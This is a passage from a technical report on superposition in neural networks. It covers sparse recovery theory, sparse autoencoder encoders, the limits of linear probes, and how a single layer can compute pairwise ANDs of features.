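At δ = 0.2 these constants are 4.2 and 8.5. They grow rapidly near the limit, reaching 68 and 138 at δ = 0.4. The 2005 theorem required δ₃ₖ + 3δ₄ₖ < 2, and its constants at δ₄ₖ = 0.2 were 8.77 for the weak features and 12.04 for the noise. Later work changed the condition, but δ must still be fairly small. Cai, Wang and Xu, in *New Bounds for Restricted Isometry Constants*, proved that δₖ < 0.307 is sufficient and constructed a matrix with δₖ below 0.5 for which some lists with k active features cannot be recovered.

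### Why the width grows only linearly in k

Coherence also gives a weak bound on the restricted isometry constant. The squared length of Az is ‖z‖₂² plus a cross term (aᵢ·aⱼ)zᵢzⱼ for each ordered pair of distinct active features. Each overlap has size at most μ, so even if every cross term has the same sign, they add up to at most (k − 1)μ‖z‖₂² in size. This gives δₖ ≤ (k − 1)μ. Since μ is at least about 1/√d, the bound is useful only for k up to order √d. It is loose for random directions, because their cross terms differ in sign and mostly cancel.

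*A Simple Proof of the Restricted Isometry Property for Random Matrices* (Baraniuk, Davenport and colleagues, 2008) takes the cancellation into account. For a fixed vector z and a random d × m matrix A, the probability that ‖Az‖₂² differs from ‖z‖₂² by more than a fraction δ of ‖z‖₂² is at most 2e^(−cd), where c depends only on δ. For each set of k features, a finite grid whose size grows exponentially in k approximates all unit-length vectors closely enough. There are at most (em/k)ᵏ such sets, so a union bound over all the grid points shows that a width d of order k log(m/k) is enough for A to nearly preserve, with high probability, the length of every vector with at most k active features.

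The uniform guarantee for linear readouts used a union bound over the same sets but needed another factor of k, because restricted isometry is a weaker condition. When the active values are 1, restricted isometry allows interference as large as δ√k on a single readout. For k = 50 and δ = 0.2 that is 1.4, which is larger than the signal. A linear readout fails on such an input, but ℓ1 minimisation still recovers the features because it uses all d activations to fit them together.

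The constants matter at realistic sizes. For a million features, a standard inequality for the singular values of random matrices, combined with a union bound over all sets of 100 features, guarantees δ₁₀₀ < 0.414 at a width of about 85,000. The corresponding width for linear readouts with error below 0.5 is 238,000. The condition fails at a width of 4,096. For any feature and the 99 others whose directions overlap with it most, some combination of the 100 directions has a squared length about 1.88 times that of its coefficient vector, so δ₁₀₀ is at least about 0.88. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to 50 active features at this width, although ℓ1 minimisation may still succeed on most inputs.

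For a fixed input, minimising the ℓ₁ norm recovers the true list of feature values z from h = Az under two conditions. The active directions must be linearly independent, and some vector y must satisfy aᵢ·y = 1 for every active feature with a positive value, aᵢ·y = −1 for every active feature with a negative value, and |aⱼ·y| < 1 for every absent feature. Then ‖z‖₁ = y·Az = y·h. For any other list ẑ with Aẑ = h, y·h is also the sum of the terms (aⱼ·y)ẑⱼ, which is at most ‖ẑ‖₁ and strictly less if ẑ uses an absent feature. Because the active directions are linearly independent, every such ẑ must use an absent feature, so z is the unique minimum.

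The shortest y that satisfies the equations for the active features has a squared length of about k/(1 − k/d). When the directions are random and independent of the active set and its signs, the absent directions are independent of y, so the tail bound from the first section applies to each aⱼ·y. These products only have to stay below 1 in absolute value, instead of below 1/2 as in the earlier readout guarantee, which alone reduces the required width by a factor of four. For a million features, 50 active and a failure probability of one per cent, ℓ1 minimisation needs a width of about 2,000, compared with Vompa's 7,646 for an error below 0.5. A layer of width 4,096 can have about 100 active features instead of 26, and recovery is exact regardless of the sizes of their values.

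### Noise and weak features

Recovery is exact only if the active features fully account for the activations. When they do not, the stable-recovery bound quickly becomes uninformative. Fifty features of value 1 form a list of length √50, about 7.1. With C₁ = 8.5, noise of length 0.84 makes the bound as large as the length of the list. In 4,096 dimensions, that noise has a standard deviation of only 0.013 per coordinate.

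The bound is pessimistic for random noise because it allows for noise in the most harmful direction. Candes and colleagues argue that no method can do fundamentally better against arbitrary noise. Even a decoder that knew the active set and fitted the values by least squares would have an error of about ν if the noise lay in the span of the active directions. If the noise is instead spread evenly over all dimensions, only a fraction k/d of its squared length lies in that span, and the least-squares error falls to about √(k/d)ν, or 0.11ν in the example. This figure assumes that the active set is known, whereas ℓ1 minimisation also has to find it.

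Many weak features can together add substantially to the bound, even when each is almost negligible. Suppose 1,000 further features each have value 0.01. Their absolute values sum to 10. Dividing that sum by √50 and multiplying by C₀ = 4.2 shows that they add 5.9 to the bound, even though their combined length is only 0.32.

The coherence condition also becomes stricter with noise. Candes and colleagues report that the condition in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* (Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov, 2006) allows at most (1 + 1/μ)/4 active features. For random directions in the illustrative layer, the limit is two active features.

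### One-pass encoders

Researchers usually estimate features in trained networks with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary (a matrix of feature directions) and an encoder that predicts feature values from activations, instead of solving an optimisation problem for each input. The standard encoder applies one linear map, adds a bias, and then applies a ReLU or keeps only the k largest results. This is fast, but the predicted values can be worse than those a full search would find with the same dictionary, a difference called the amortisation gap. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap disappears only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal sparse list of feature values for every input.

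*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that the gap cannot be zero for a one-pass encoder when m exceeds d and at least two features can be active together. For nonnegative features and no bias, the argument goes as follows. When feature j is active alone, the ReLU must output zero for every other feature i, so rᵢ·aⱼ cannot be positive. When i and j are both active with value 1, the readout of i is 1 + rᵢ·aⱼ and must equal 1, so rᵢ·aⱼ must be zero. The matrix of these products would then be the identity, which has rank m, but its rank cannot exceed d. This is why the ReLU readout of the triangle fails on pairs.

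The theorem rules out only exact recovery of every allowed input, so an encoder with a tiny error would also have a nonzero gap. O'Neill and colleagues point out that the theorem does not contradict earlier proofs that trained one-pass encoders usually find the correct active set when the inputs are random. The lower bound of Garg and colleagues is a better guide to the size of the problem, since even an approximate one-pass readout needs a width nearly quadratic in k to work on every input.

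In experiments with synthetic data, O'Neill and colleagues measured how closely the recovered feature values correlated with the true ones. They first trained encoders directly on the true values, with 16 features in 8 dimensions and 3 active at a time. The best encoder with a hidden layer reached a correlation about 0.1 higher than the one-pass encoder, and the gap was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and 20 active. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, iterative sparse coding reached a correlation more than 10 per cent higher than the other methods did. Its advantage was largest at the sizes where recovery is possible according to compressed sensing theory.

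In a language model, an encoder with a hidden layer found features that were more interpretable than the one-pass encoder's, but an iterative method did not. O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,896 directions on a 768-dimensional layer of GPT-2 Small. A language model described each of 500 features per method, and a second instance of that model used the description to predict which texts would activate the feature. The median score for these predictions was about 0.6 for both the one-pass encoder and an iterative method with 100 steps per batch, and 0.83 for an encoder with a hidden layer. O'Neill and colleagues think poor training probably limited the iterative method, and they have no explanation for why the hidden layer helped.

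### Iterative refinement in practice

Vompa's IHT-SAE takes a standard encoder's output as its first estimate ẑ and refines it by iterative hard thresholding (IHT). Each iteration subtracts the reconstruction Aẑ from the activations and projects the remainder onto every feature direction. It then adds a learned multiple of these projections to ẑ and keeps at most the k largest positive values.

In the triangle, with true values (1, 0.4, 0), the initial readouts are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, so the encoder returns (0.8, 0, 0) and misses the second feature. Subtracting 0.8a₁ from the activations removes most of the first feature's interference with the second. The readouts of the remainder are 0, 0.3 and −0.3, and with a step size of 1 the next estimate is (0.8, 0.3, 0). The two estimates after that are (0.95, 0.3, 0) and (0.95, 0.375, 0), and the estimates converge to the true values.

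Vompa compared this method with the one-pass encoder and with a matching-pursuit autoencoder, which adds features one at a time. The tests used one layer of CLIP, an image model, and one layer of the language model Qwen3-4B, with 32 active features and dictionaries four times the layer width. The table gives the share of variance that each reconstruction explained and the increase in the model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaced the original activations, averaged over three training runs.

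| Decoder | CLIP: variance explained | CLIP: added loss | Qwen3-4B: variance explained | Qwen3-4B: added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.9989 | 0.100 |
| IHT, 4 iterations | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.9989 | 0.098 |
| IHT, 8 iterations | 0.758 | 0.023 | 0.9989 | 0.125 |
| IHT, 16 iterations | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.9988 | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 iterations | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.9990 | 0.041 |

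On CLIP, four IHT iterations cut the added loss roughly in half. On Qwen3-4B, the improvement from four iterations was smaller than the variation between training runs, and eight or sixteen iterations made the loss worse. Matching pursuit had the best averages on both models and used about as much computation as sixteen IHT iterations. Vompa attributes matching pursuit's advantage on Qwen3-4B to a few very large feature values, which a greedy method removes before it estimates the smaller ones. The measured distribution of values fits this explanation, but Vompa did not test it by changing the distribution. These results concern reconstruction, and a better reconstruction does not prove that the recovered features are the ones the network uses.

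Like a one-pass encoder, a network's next layer applies only one linear map and an activation function. That may not be enough to use a feature, even if an outside decoder can recover it by solving an optimisation problem. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement iterative sparse decoding over several layers, but calls the connection to how actual language models work speculative.

### When the dictionary is unknown

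The recovery theorems assume that the decoder knows A. For a trained network, researchers have to estimate A from activations, and errors in the estimate act as additional noise. If each learned direction has a cosine of 0.9 with the true one, its error has length 0.45. For 50 active features with unrelated errors, the total error has length about 3.2, nearly four times the 0.84 at which the stable-recovery bound becomes useless. Staying below 0.84 would require cosines above 0.993. The theorems also require a bound on the length of the noise, but when the dictionary is unknown, nobody can separate noise in the activations from the contribution of missing features.

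*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* proves that, under strong conditions, the activations determine the dictionary A. Every input must have at most k active features. There must also be a fixed γ > 0 such that ‖Av‖₂ ≥ γ‖v‖₂ for every v with at most 2k nonzero values. This is the lower bound in the restricted isometry property. Finally, the feature values must vary enough that, for each set of k features, the lists of values that use only those features do not fit into finitely many subspaces of dimension less than k.

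Suppose another dictionary meets the same kind of lower bound and reproduces every activation vector exactly. It cannot use fewer than k features per input. If it has the same size and the same k, it is the original dictionary, up to the order of the features. If it has fewer directions, it must use at least 2k of them for some input. For example, a dictionary could have one fewer direction by replacing "tree" and "sidewalk" with a single feature for both, but describing a tree alone would then take the combined feature and a second one to cancel the sidewalk. The theorem does not exclude larger dictionaries that use k or more features per input, and this gap matters because nobody knows m for a trained network.

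No finite dataset can meet the variation condition when k is at least two, because finitely many lists always fit into finitely many lines. The condition would also require data for each of the e⁵⁴² sets of 50 features that can be chosen from a million. A second theorem in the same work does not require an exact fit or the correct dictionary size. It shows that a dictionary with too few directions still approximately recovers the most common true features if its reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the best possible and it uses the right number of active features per input. For each pair of features, the data must include inputs that activate one without the other, because no method can separate two features that always occur together. The theorem still assumes that an exact sparse dictionary underlies the activations.

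## Computing logical ANDs in a single layer

A network's layers also combine stored features into new ones, without a sparse optimiser to remove the interference first. Hänni and colleagues asked how many new features a single layer can compute when it has far fewer neurons than new features.

The test case is the universal AND task. The input consists of m features with values 0 or 1, of which at most k are 1. For every pair of features, the layer must compute the logical AND, which is 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. The layer's d neurons must give an ε-linear representation of these ANDs, with every readout error below ε.

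Without an activation function, any readout of the AND of two features a and b has an error of at least 1/4 on some input. For any linear readout with a constant offset, the values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same sum as the values at (0, 1) and (1, 0). The correct answers sum to 1 for the first pair and 0 for the second, so the four errors add up to at least 1 and the largest is at least 1/4. The readout (zₐ + z_b)/2 − 1/4, where zₐ and z_b are the features' values, attains this minimum.

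An error of 1/4 is small enough to tell whether both features in a pair are active, but too large when several ANDs are combined. For example, on every input, these linear readouts give the same estimate for the AND of features 1 and 2 plus the AND of 3 and 4 as they do for the AND of 1 and 3 plus the AND of 2 and 4. Yet when only features 1 and 2 are active, the first sum is 1 and the second is 0.

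The obvious solution uses one neuron for each pair of features to compute ReLU(zₐ + z_b − 1), which exactly equals their AND. For a million features, this takes about 5 × 10¹¹ neurons.

### Sharing neurons between pairs

The construction of Hänni and colleagues saves neurons by using each one for many pairs. It connects each feature to each neuron at random, with probability

p = log²m / √d.

Each connection has weight 1, and each neuron has bias −1. If n active features connect to a neuron, it outputs n − 1, or zero when n is 0, so its output is nonzero only when at least two of its features are active. The readout for the AND of a and b averages the outputs of all neurons connected to both. There are p²d = log⁴m such neurons on average.

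A small example on a cube, with regular instead of random connections, shows how the averaging works. Eight features sit at the corners of the cube, and each of 14 neurons connects to four of them. Six neurons correspond to the faces, six to the rectangles that cut the cube through two opposite edges, and two to the regular tetrahedra on alternate corners. Any two corners then share exactly three neurons, and any three corners share one. The layer has to compute 28 pairwise ANDs with these 14 neurons.

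Suppose that only features 1 and 2 are active. Each of the three neurons connected to both features outputs 1, and every other neuron outputs 0. The readout for the pair (1, 2) is therefore 1, as it should be. The pair (1, 3) also has three neurons, one of which is also connected to feature 2, so its readout is 1/3 instead of 0. A pair with no active feature has a readout of 1/3 if some neuron is connected to both of its features and to features 1 and 2, and 0 otherwise. Any threshold between 1/3 and 1 identifies the active pair.

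The error grows with the number of active features. If feature 1 is active and feature 3 is not, every other active feature adds 1/3 to the readout for (1, 3), so with k active features the readout is (k − 1)/3. With four active features, this false reading reaches 1, the same value as a correct reading with two. The number of neurons that three features share, divided by the number that two share, determines how fast the error grows. This ratio is 1/3 on the cube and about p with random connections, where p shrinks as the layer gets wider.

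### The error in each case

Roughly log⁴m neurons connect to both features in a pair (a, b). For each of these neurons, let N be the number of other active features that connect to it. The neuron outputs 1 + N if a and b are both active, and N if only one is active. In both cases the readout error is the average of N over these neurons.

Each other active feature connects to a fraction p of the neurons, or about log⁶m/√d of them. At most k features can do this, so at most about k log⁶m/√d neurons have the wrong output. Sparsity also limits the error of each neuron to k. Multiplying the two limits and dividing by log⁴m gives the bound of Hänni and colleagues, which is of order

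k² log²m / √d.

This is too high by a factor of about k, because it assigns the largest possible error to every affected neuron. The average of N is only about kp, or k log²m/√d.

If neither a nor b is active, a neuron gives a wrong output only when at least two other active features connect to it. Any two active features both connect to about p² log⁴m = log⁸m/d of the neurons, and there are fewer than k² such pairs. With at most k for the error of each neuron, the average is of order

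k³ log⁴m / d.

This error is smaller because it takes a second coincidence, which contributes another factor of p. Again, one factor of k is unnecessary.

Both bounds use sparsity to limit how many features can interfere. They also require the connections to be independent, so that three or four features share no more neurons than chance would predict. If related features in a trained network shared many neurons and were often active together, the errors could be much larger. Averaging over log⁴m neurons keeps the actual counts close to their expected values for every pair at once.

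The second result bounds the average error over pairs, not the error of the worst pair. At the width the theorem requires, log⁸m/d is less than 1. Most pairs with no active feature therefore have no error, while a few have an error of at least 1/log⁴m. For large enough m, 1/log⁴m is still below any fixed ε.

For one fixed input, a bound fails with a probability that shrinks faster than any power of 1/m. There are only about mᵏ possible inputs, so a union bound covers all of them if k stays fixed as m grows. Hänni and colleagues conclude that a layer with a width of order log⁸m/ε² can then compute every pairwise AND to within ε on every allowed input.

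The construction extends to ANDs of n features if the bias is −(n − 1). Some neurons must then connect to all n features, which requires p to be about log²m/d^(1/n). When all but one of the n features are active, the error is again about kp, so it falls only as d^(−1/n). For ANDs of four features, halving the error takes sixteen times as many neurons.

### What the logarithms hide

As Shi and colleagues point out, log₂⁸m is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features. Dividing by ε² gives a width of 4 × 10¹¹ for ε = 1/4, which is slightly less than one neuron per pair, although a linear readout achieves the same ε without any neurons. For ε = 0.1, the width is about five neurons per pair. The construction is undefined in a layer of width 4,096, because the formula for the probability p gives 6.2, which is greater than 1.

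Most of this width comes from the proof rather than the task. Hänni and colleagues combine the errors into a single bound of order log⁴m/√d, although the larger of the two terms is only log²m/√d for fixed k. Using that term directly would replace the log⁸m in the width with log⁴m, which is about 158,000 for a million features.

Choosing p for a particular problem size reduces the width further. Suppose there are a million features, at most 10 are active, and the maximum error is 1/2. With p = 0.025, an exponential tail bound shows that about 280,000 neurons are enough to read every AND correctly on one fixed input with 99 per cent probability. A union bound over all inputs raises this to about 1.9 million, which is more than the number of input features but over 250,000 times fewer than one neuron per pair. Both figures come from adding up the failure probabilities of individual readouts.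 ANDs that share an input tend to fail together, and Li and colleagues include this effect in their sharp thresholds for this task.

### When the inputs are already in superposition

So far, each neuron has received the exact values of its features, but in a deep network the features usually arrive in superposition. Hänni and colleagues handle this by putting a linear readout in front of the same construction. Each neuron then adds up the readouts of its features instead of their true values. The readout and the sum are both linear and can be combined into a single linear map, so the network still needs only one layer.

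The readout errors now add up inside each neuron. A neuron connects to about mp features, nearly all of them absent, and each readout has an error of about √(k/d). If these errors have random signs, their sum is about

√(mp · k/d).

This sum must stay well below 1, the difference that one active feature makes. Since p is about 1/√d up to logarithms, mk must be smaller than d^(3/2). For fixed k, the width must therefore grow at least as fast as m^(2/3), again up to logarithms, which is the width Hänni and colleagues give in their abstract.

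Their theorem for superposed inputs, however, gives a width of order √m/ε². The appendix derives it from a more general theorem about computing the ANDs of a chosen list of pairs. With input errors of about 1/√d, the general theorem requires d^(3/2) to be at least the number of pairs, up to logarithmic factors. There are about m²/2 pairs among m features, so computing all their ANDs requires a width of m^(4/3). This is more than m, so the derivation does not give √m. The sparse construction itself supports a width of m^(2/3), as in the abstract. A width of √m is still sufficient when exactly k features are active, because the same paper proves a stronger result for dense random layers.

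At realistic sizes, even m^(2/3) underestimates the required width. For a million features, it equals 10,000. But suppose that 10 features are active, that each pair shares about 170 neurons, as in the calculation for exact inputs, and that the noise in each neuron may be as large as 1/2. The condition then requires a width of about 650,000. In a layer of width 4,096 with p = 0.025, the noise in each neuron would be about 8, compared with a signal of 1.

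### Random layers compute ANDs too

The third theorem concerns an untrained layer with no biases, whose weights are independent normal variables with mean zero. Hänni and colleagues show that such a layer also has an ε-linear representation of every pairwise AND, at a width of order 1/ε² up to logarithmic factors in m.

The readout for a and b uses only the signs of the weights. It adds the outputs of neurons whose weights from a and b have the same sign, subtracts the outputs of the others, and multiplies the total by a constant. Consider four neurons, one for each combination of signs, whose weights have magnitude u from a and v from b. Suppose no other feature is active.

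If a and b are both active, the neuron with two positive weights outputs u + v and the one with two negative weights outputs 0. The two neurons with mixed signs together output |u − v|. The readout is u + v − |u − v|, which is positive because it equals twice the smaller of u and v. If only a is active, one neuron with matching signs and one with mixed signs each output u, and these cancel in the readout. Without the ReLU, the four outputs would also cancel when both features are active.

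In a random layer, these cancellations are exact only on average, and other active features also shift every neuron's input. With k active features, a true AND contributes about 0.25/√k per neuron on average, while the typical size of a neuron's output is √(k/2). Averaging over d neurons and scaling a true AND to 1 gives an error with a standard deviation of about 2.8k/√d. In a layer of width 4,096 with 10 active features, this is 0.42. Under the normal approximation, the layer needs about 170,000 neurons to bring all 5 × 10¹¹ errors below 1/2 on one fixed input with 99 per cent probability. The sparse construction needs about 280,000 for the same task.

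A random layer also avoids the main problem with superposed inputs, because it acts on the activation vector directly. It doesn't first read out a million features, so their readout errors never add up inside a neuron. Hänni and colleagues conclude that m can be any fixed power of d, with an error that still falls as 1/√d up to logarithmic factors. This covers the width of √m. The result requires all activation vectors to have nearly the same length, because the readout of a true AND shrinks as more features become active. If the number of active features varies, they first pass the activations through two extra layers that equalise their length.

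The theorem shows that all these ANDs can be read, but not that a later layer can use all of them. A network can compute and pass on only a limited number of chosen ANDs in superposition, and a computation over many layers also needs error correction between steps.

### Why a successful probe is weak evidence

Researchers often look for a feature in a network by training a probe, usually a linear classifier that predicts the feature from a layer's activations. If a probe can detect whether a text is both in French and about law, that is not enough to show that the network has learned the concept of French legal text. When the layer's input represents "French" and "law" separately, a sufficiently wide layer of random weights would make their AND readable too, even though training has not shaped that layer and nothing later in the network needs to use the AND.

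Hänni and colleagues therefore warn that a probe's success may be weak evidence that a network uses a concept, even if the direction explains a large share of the variance. They also question how many sparse autoencoder features the network uses. The random-layer result may explain why Sam Marks found that probes on language models could recover the exclusive or (XOR) of arbitrary pairs of features. The XOR is 1 when exactly one of the two features is active. It equals zₐ + z_b minus twice the AND, so a probe can read it wherever it can read the two features and their AND.

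A failed probe is also hard to interpret. As Shi and colleagues note, the theorem constructs its readout from the layer's weights and does not guarantee that a probe trained on limited data will find it. A better test of whether the network uses an AND is to alter the part of the activations that encodes the AND and check whether the output changes as expected.

### What training finds

None of the three theorems predicts which solution training will reach. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained small networks on the universal AND task, usually with 100 features, 3 of them active, and 1,000 neurons. The networks received the exact feature values, and a second linear layer learned the readouts. Most pairs contain no active feature, so he weighted the loss to give equal importance to the groups of pairs with zero, one and two active features.

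Unlike in the sparse construction, every neuron in the trained networks responded to every feature and contributed to every AND. Almost every weight in a neuron took one of two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the features and −0.25 for the rest. The pattern persisted even when there were enough neurons to give each of the 4,950 feature pairs its own.

For a pair of features (a, b), neurons fall into four classes according to their weights from a and b. These weights are the column headings in the table, which shows each class's output for a bias of 0.05, without interference from other features.

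| Active features | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.1 and −0.25 | −0.25 and 0.1 | −0.25 and −0.25 | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Only b | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Only a | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The readout adds the first and last classes, subtracts the two middle ones and multiplies the result by four. This is the same sign rule as in the random layer. Other combinations of the four classes give the other logical functions of a and b, including XOR. The XOR readout needs larger weights than the readout of a single feature. Newgas suggests this is why probes for single features can still work on new data, since training usually penalises large weights.

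To explain why training favors the dense solution, Newgas estimated how much the other active features disturb each readout. His estimate of the error variance is of order k²/d for the dense circuit and k/(√d log²m) for the sparse construction. By this estimate, the dense circuit is more accurate when k is below √d/log²m. Its individual neurons are noisier, but the readout averages over all d neurons instead of only log⁴m. With his typical weights, the formula gives a standard deviation of at most about 0.3 for 3 active features and 1,000 neurons. Dense weights also reduce the penalty on large weights during training.

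Newgas says that several approximations in this analysis lack rigorous proof. One is that the ReLU reduces the variance by the same constant factor in both designs. This is inaccurate for the sparse construction when neither a nor b is active. A neuron then gives a wrong output only if two other active features connect to it, which happens with probability about k²p²/2. Averaging over p²d neurons gives a variance of about k²/(2d), the same order as for the dense circuit. The dense circuit therefore scales better only for pairs with at least one active feature. His loss gives these pairs much more weight than their number alone would.

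The experiments are also too small to test this comparison. With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, the formula for p gives 0.67 with natural logarithms, so the "sparse" construction would connect most features to most neurons. With base 2 it gives 1.4, and the construction is undefined. The condition on k also fails, because three features are active and √d/log²m is at most 1.5. The trained networks show that gradient descent can find a dense solution to this task, but not that it would still find a dense solution rather than a sparse one in a much wider layer.

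Training also found other solutions when more features were active. When about 10 or more of the 100 features were active, and especially when the layer had no more neurons than features, some networks just added the two inputs and multiplied the sum by 0.4. Others left the first layer at its random initial weights and learned only the readouts. Newgas got a similar pattern of readouts when he froze the first layer at random values. Training the first layer improved the loss only by a constant factor, and he doubts that the clean two-valued weights would appear outside toy models.

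The task and the loss can favour sparse connections instead. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a network that applies a ReLU to each feature separately, trained with a loss that penalises the fourth power of each error. According to Shi and colleagues, each feature used only 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons. This pattern resembles the sparse construction of Hänni and colleagues, but the match is only suggestive because the network computes continuous values instead of logical ANDs.

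## How shared features make errors dependent

A layer that computes every pairwise AND has far more outputs than features, and outputs that share a feature also share its interference. Their errors are therefore dependent, even when the interference on different features is independent. In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) worked out how this dependence changes the width a layer needs. This report cited that paper earlier as *The Ball and the Box*, after the heading of its appendix.

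In the model, a layer of width d stores m features with values 0 or 1. An input activates k features, chosen uniformly at random. The coordinates of the feature directions are independent normal variables with mean zero and variance 1/d, so each direction has length close to one. The activation vector h is the sum of the active directions.

A separate threshold unit, called a gate, then computes the AND of each pair of features. The gate for features i and j adds the readouts aᵢ·h and aⱼ·h and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a fixed number θ, called the bias. Without interference, the sum would equal the number of active features in the pair, so any bias between 1 and 2 would work, and 3/2 is the obvious choice. Hänni and colleagues tried to use fewer neurons, whereas here we count only the width d of the vector that all the gates read.

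### The exact distribution of the readouts

The readouts in this model have a simple exact distribution. Let H = ‖h‖²/k, which averages 1 and has a standard deviation of √(2/d), and let σ = √(kH/d). Then

- the readout of active feature i is H + σ(Zᵢ − Z̄),
- the readout of absent feature j is σWⱼ,

where all the Z and W are independent standard normal variables, also independent of H, and Z̄ is the average of the k variables Zᵢ.

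The proof fixes h and derives the distribution of each direction's inner product with it. The absent directions do not contribute to h, so their inner products with it are independent normal variables with variance ‖h‖²/d = σ². The k active directions contribute to h symmetrically, so each equals h/k plus a remainder, which is independent of h because the variables are normal. An active direction's inner product with h is therefore ‖h‖²/k = H plus σ(Zᵢ − Z̄), where the average Z̄ is subtracted because the k remainders must sum to zero. Li and colleagues credit the identity to work on sparse superposition codes, which transmit a message as a sum of a few random vectors. Joseph and Barron (2012), in *Fast Sparse Superposition Codes have Exponentially Small Error Probability for R < C*, use such conditional distributions to analyse a decoder.

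In this model, a theorem replaces the assumption that interference is independent normal noise. Given the length of h, the noise is exactly independent across the absent features and nearly independent across the active ones, with a correlation of −1/(k − 1) between any two active features. However, the randomness comes from drawing the directions, so the theorem does not describe how errors vary across the inputs to one fixed network.

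Gates that share a feature have dependent errors, even if the features themselves are independent. If "dog" is active and its readout is 0.25 too high, each of the almost one million gates that pair "dog" with an absent feature loses half of its margin of 1/2. An absent feature with an unusually high readout also reduces the margin of all k gates that pair it with an active feature.

### Errors that arrive together

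Let X be the number of wrong outputs on one input. Success can mean that the average of X tends to zero as the layer grows, or that the probability of X = 0 tends to one. The first implies the second, because the probability of at least one error cannot exceed the average number of errors. The reverse may not hold when errors cluster. If one input in a thousand produced 5,000 errors and the rest produced none, the average would be 5, yet 99.9 per cent of inputs would have no errors.

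A milder version of this happens in a layer of width 4,096 with a million features, 20 of them active, and a bias of 3/2. Integrating the exact distribution numerically gives an average of about 8 wrong outputs per input, but roughly three quarters of inputs have none and the rest have about 30 each.

The relevant quantity is the probability of having no errors if a single error makes the whole set of answers useless, and the average number of errors if each wrong answer does separate harm.

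Dependence between errors does not change their average count, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages however the terms are related. Li and colleagues show that requiring a small average count is equivalent, to leading order, to using the union bound. The difference between the two criteria therefore measures how much the union bound overestimates the probability of an error when gates share features.

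### The ball and the box

The largest group of gates at risk is the k(m − k) gates with exactly one active feature. Each gate has two noise values, one from its active feature and one from its absent feature, which can be plotted in units of σ as a point in a plane. A gate fails if the sum of its two coordinates exceeds the margin divided by σ, so the largest sum determines whether any of these gates fails.

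If every gate had its own independent noise, the N = k(m − k) points would roughly fill a disc of radius √(2 ln N), the usual estimate for the largest of N normal variables. The largest sum of a point's two coordinates in this disc is √2 times the radius.

In the actual layer, the points form a grid. The horizontal coordinate takes only k different values, one for each active feature, and the vertical coordinate takes m − k. The grid fills a rectangle that extends to

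λ₁ = √(2 ln k) horizontally and λ₀ = √(2 ln(m − k)) vertically,

so the largest sum is λ₁ + λ₀. The corners of the rectangle lie on the circle, since λ₁² + λ₀² = 2 ln N, and the rest of it lies inside.

For 20 active features out of a million, λ₁ is 2.45 and λ₀ is 5.26. The largest sum is 8.20 for the disc and 7.70 for the rectangle. The disc reaches its maximum where both coordinates are 4.10, but at least one of the 20 active features has noise that large on only about one input in 2,400. When one does, about 20 absent features typically also have values above 4.10, and each forms a failing pair with that active feature. These rare inputs raise the average number of failing pairs, although most inputs have no pair near that part of the disc.

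The same reasoning covers gates that add their readouts with other weights w₁, …, wᵣ. Call the largest weighted sum of noise the reach, and the distance between the noiseless sum and the bias the margin. The required width is then approximately

d = k × (reach / margin)²,

for whichever class of gates requires the most. A class consists of the gates with the same pattern of active and absent inputs. For the average count, the reach is the length of the weight vector times √(2 ln N), where N is the size of the class. This is the ball. For the probability of no error, when the layer has a gate for every combination of features, the reach is the sum of |wₗ|λ₁ over the active inputs and |wₗ|λ₀ over the absent ones. This is the box.

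Sharing does not always help. For a logical OR with a bias of 1/2, the critical gates are those whose two inputs are both absent. The rectangle is then a square whose corner touches the circle where the sum is largest, so the two criteria require the same leading-order width. Only gates that mix active and absent features make these widths differ.

The effect of sharing also depends on which gates the layer contains. If no two gates share a feature, the noise is independent and the ball gives the right answer for both criteria. Li and colleagues analysed an intermediate case in which each active feature has D absent partners of its own. In that case, sharing lowers the requirement only when D exceeds k. A network that computes a few selected ANDs per feature may therefore gain nothing from the dependence, in which case the union bound is accurate to leading order.

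### Choosing the bias

A bias of 3/2 gives the same margin to gates with one active feature and gates with two. In the example, 20 million gates have one active feature and only 190 have two. The larger group has more extreme noise, so it should have the larger margin.

With a bias of θ, the margin is θ − 1 for gates with one active feature and 2 − θ for gates with two, so the margins always sum to one. In the box, the corresponding reaches are λ₁ + λ₀ and 2λ₁. The best bias divides the total margin in proportion to these reaches, which sum to 3λ₁ + λ₀, so the required width becomes k(3λ₁ + λ₀)². In the example, the best bias is about 1.61 instead of 1.5, which gives gates with one active feature 61 per cent of the margin.

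Combining the two criteria with the two choices of bias gives four thresholds. Each becomes sharp as k and m/k both grow without bound, meaning that the criterion holds at any width a fixed percentage above the threshold and fails at any width a fixed percentage below it. The third column applies when ln k is negligible compared with ln m, and the last column gives the value of the full formula for k = 20 and m = 1,000,000.

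| Criterion and bias | Full formula | Limit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average count tends to zero, bias 3/2 | 8k(λ₁² + λ₀²) | 16k ln m | 5,380 |
| No error with high probability, bias 3/2 | 4k(λ₁ + λ₀)² | 8k ln m | 4,748 |
| Average count tends to zero, best bias | 2k(√2 λ₁ + √(λ₁² + λ₀²))² | 4k ln m | 3,430 |
| No error with high probability, best bias | k(3λ₁ + λ₀)² | 2k ln m | 3,175 |

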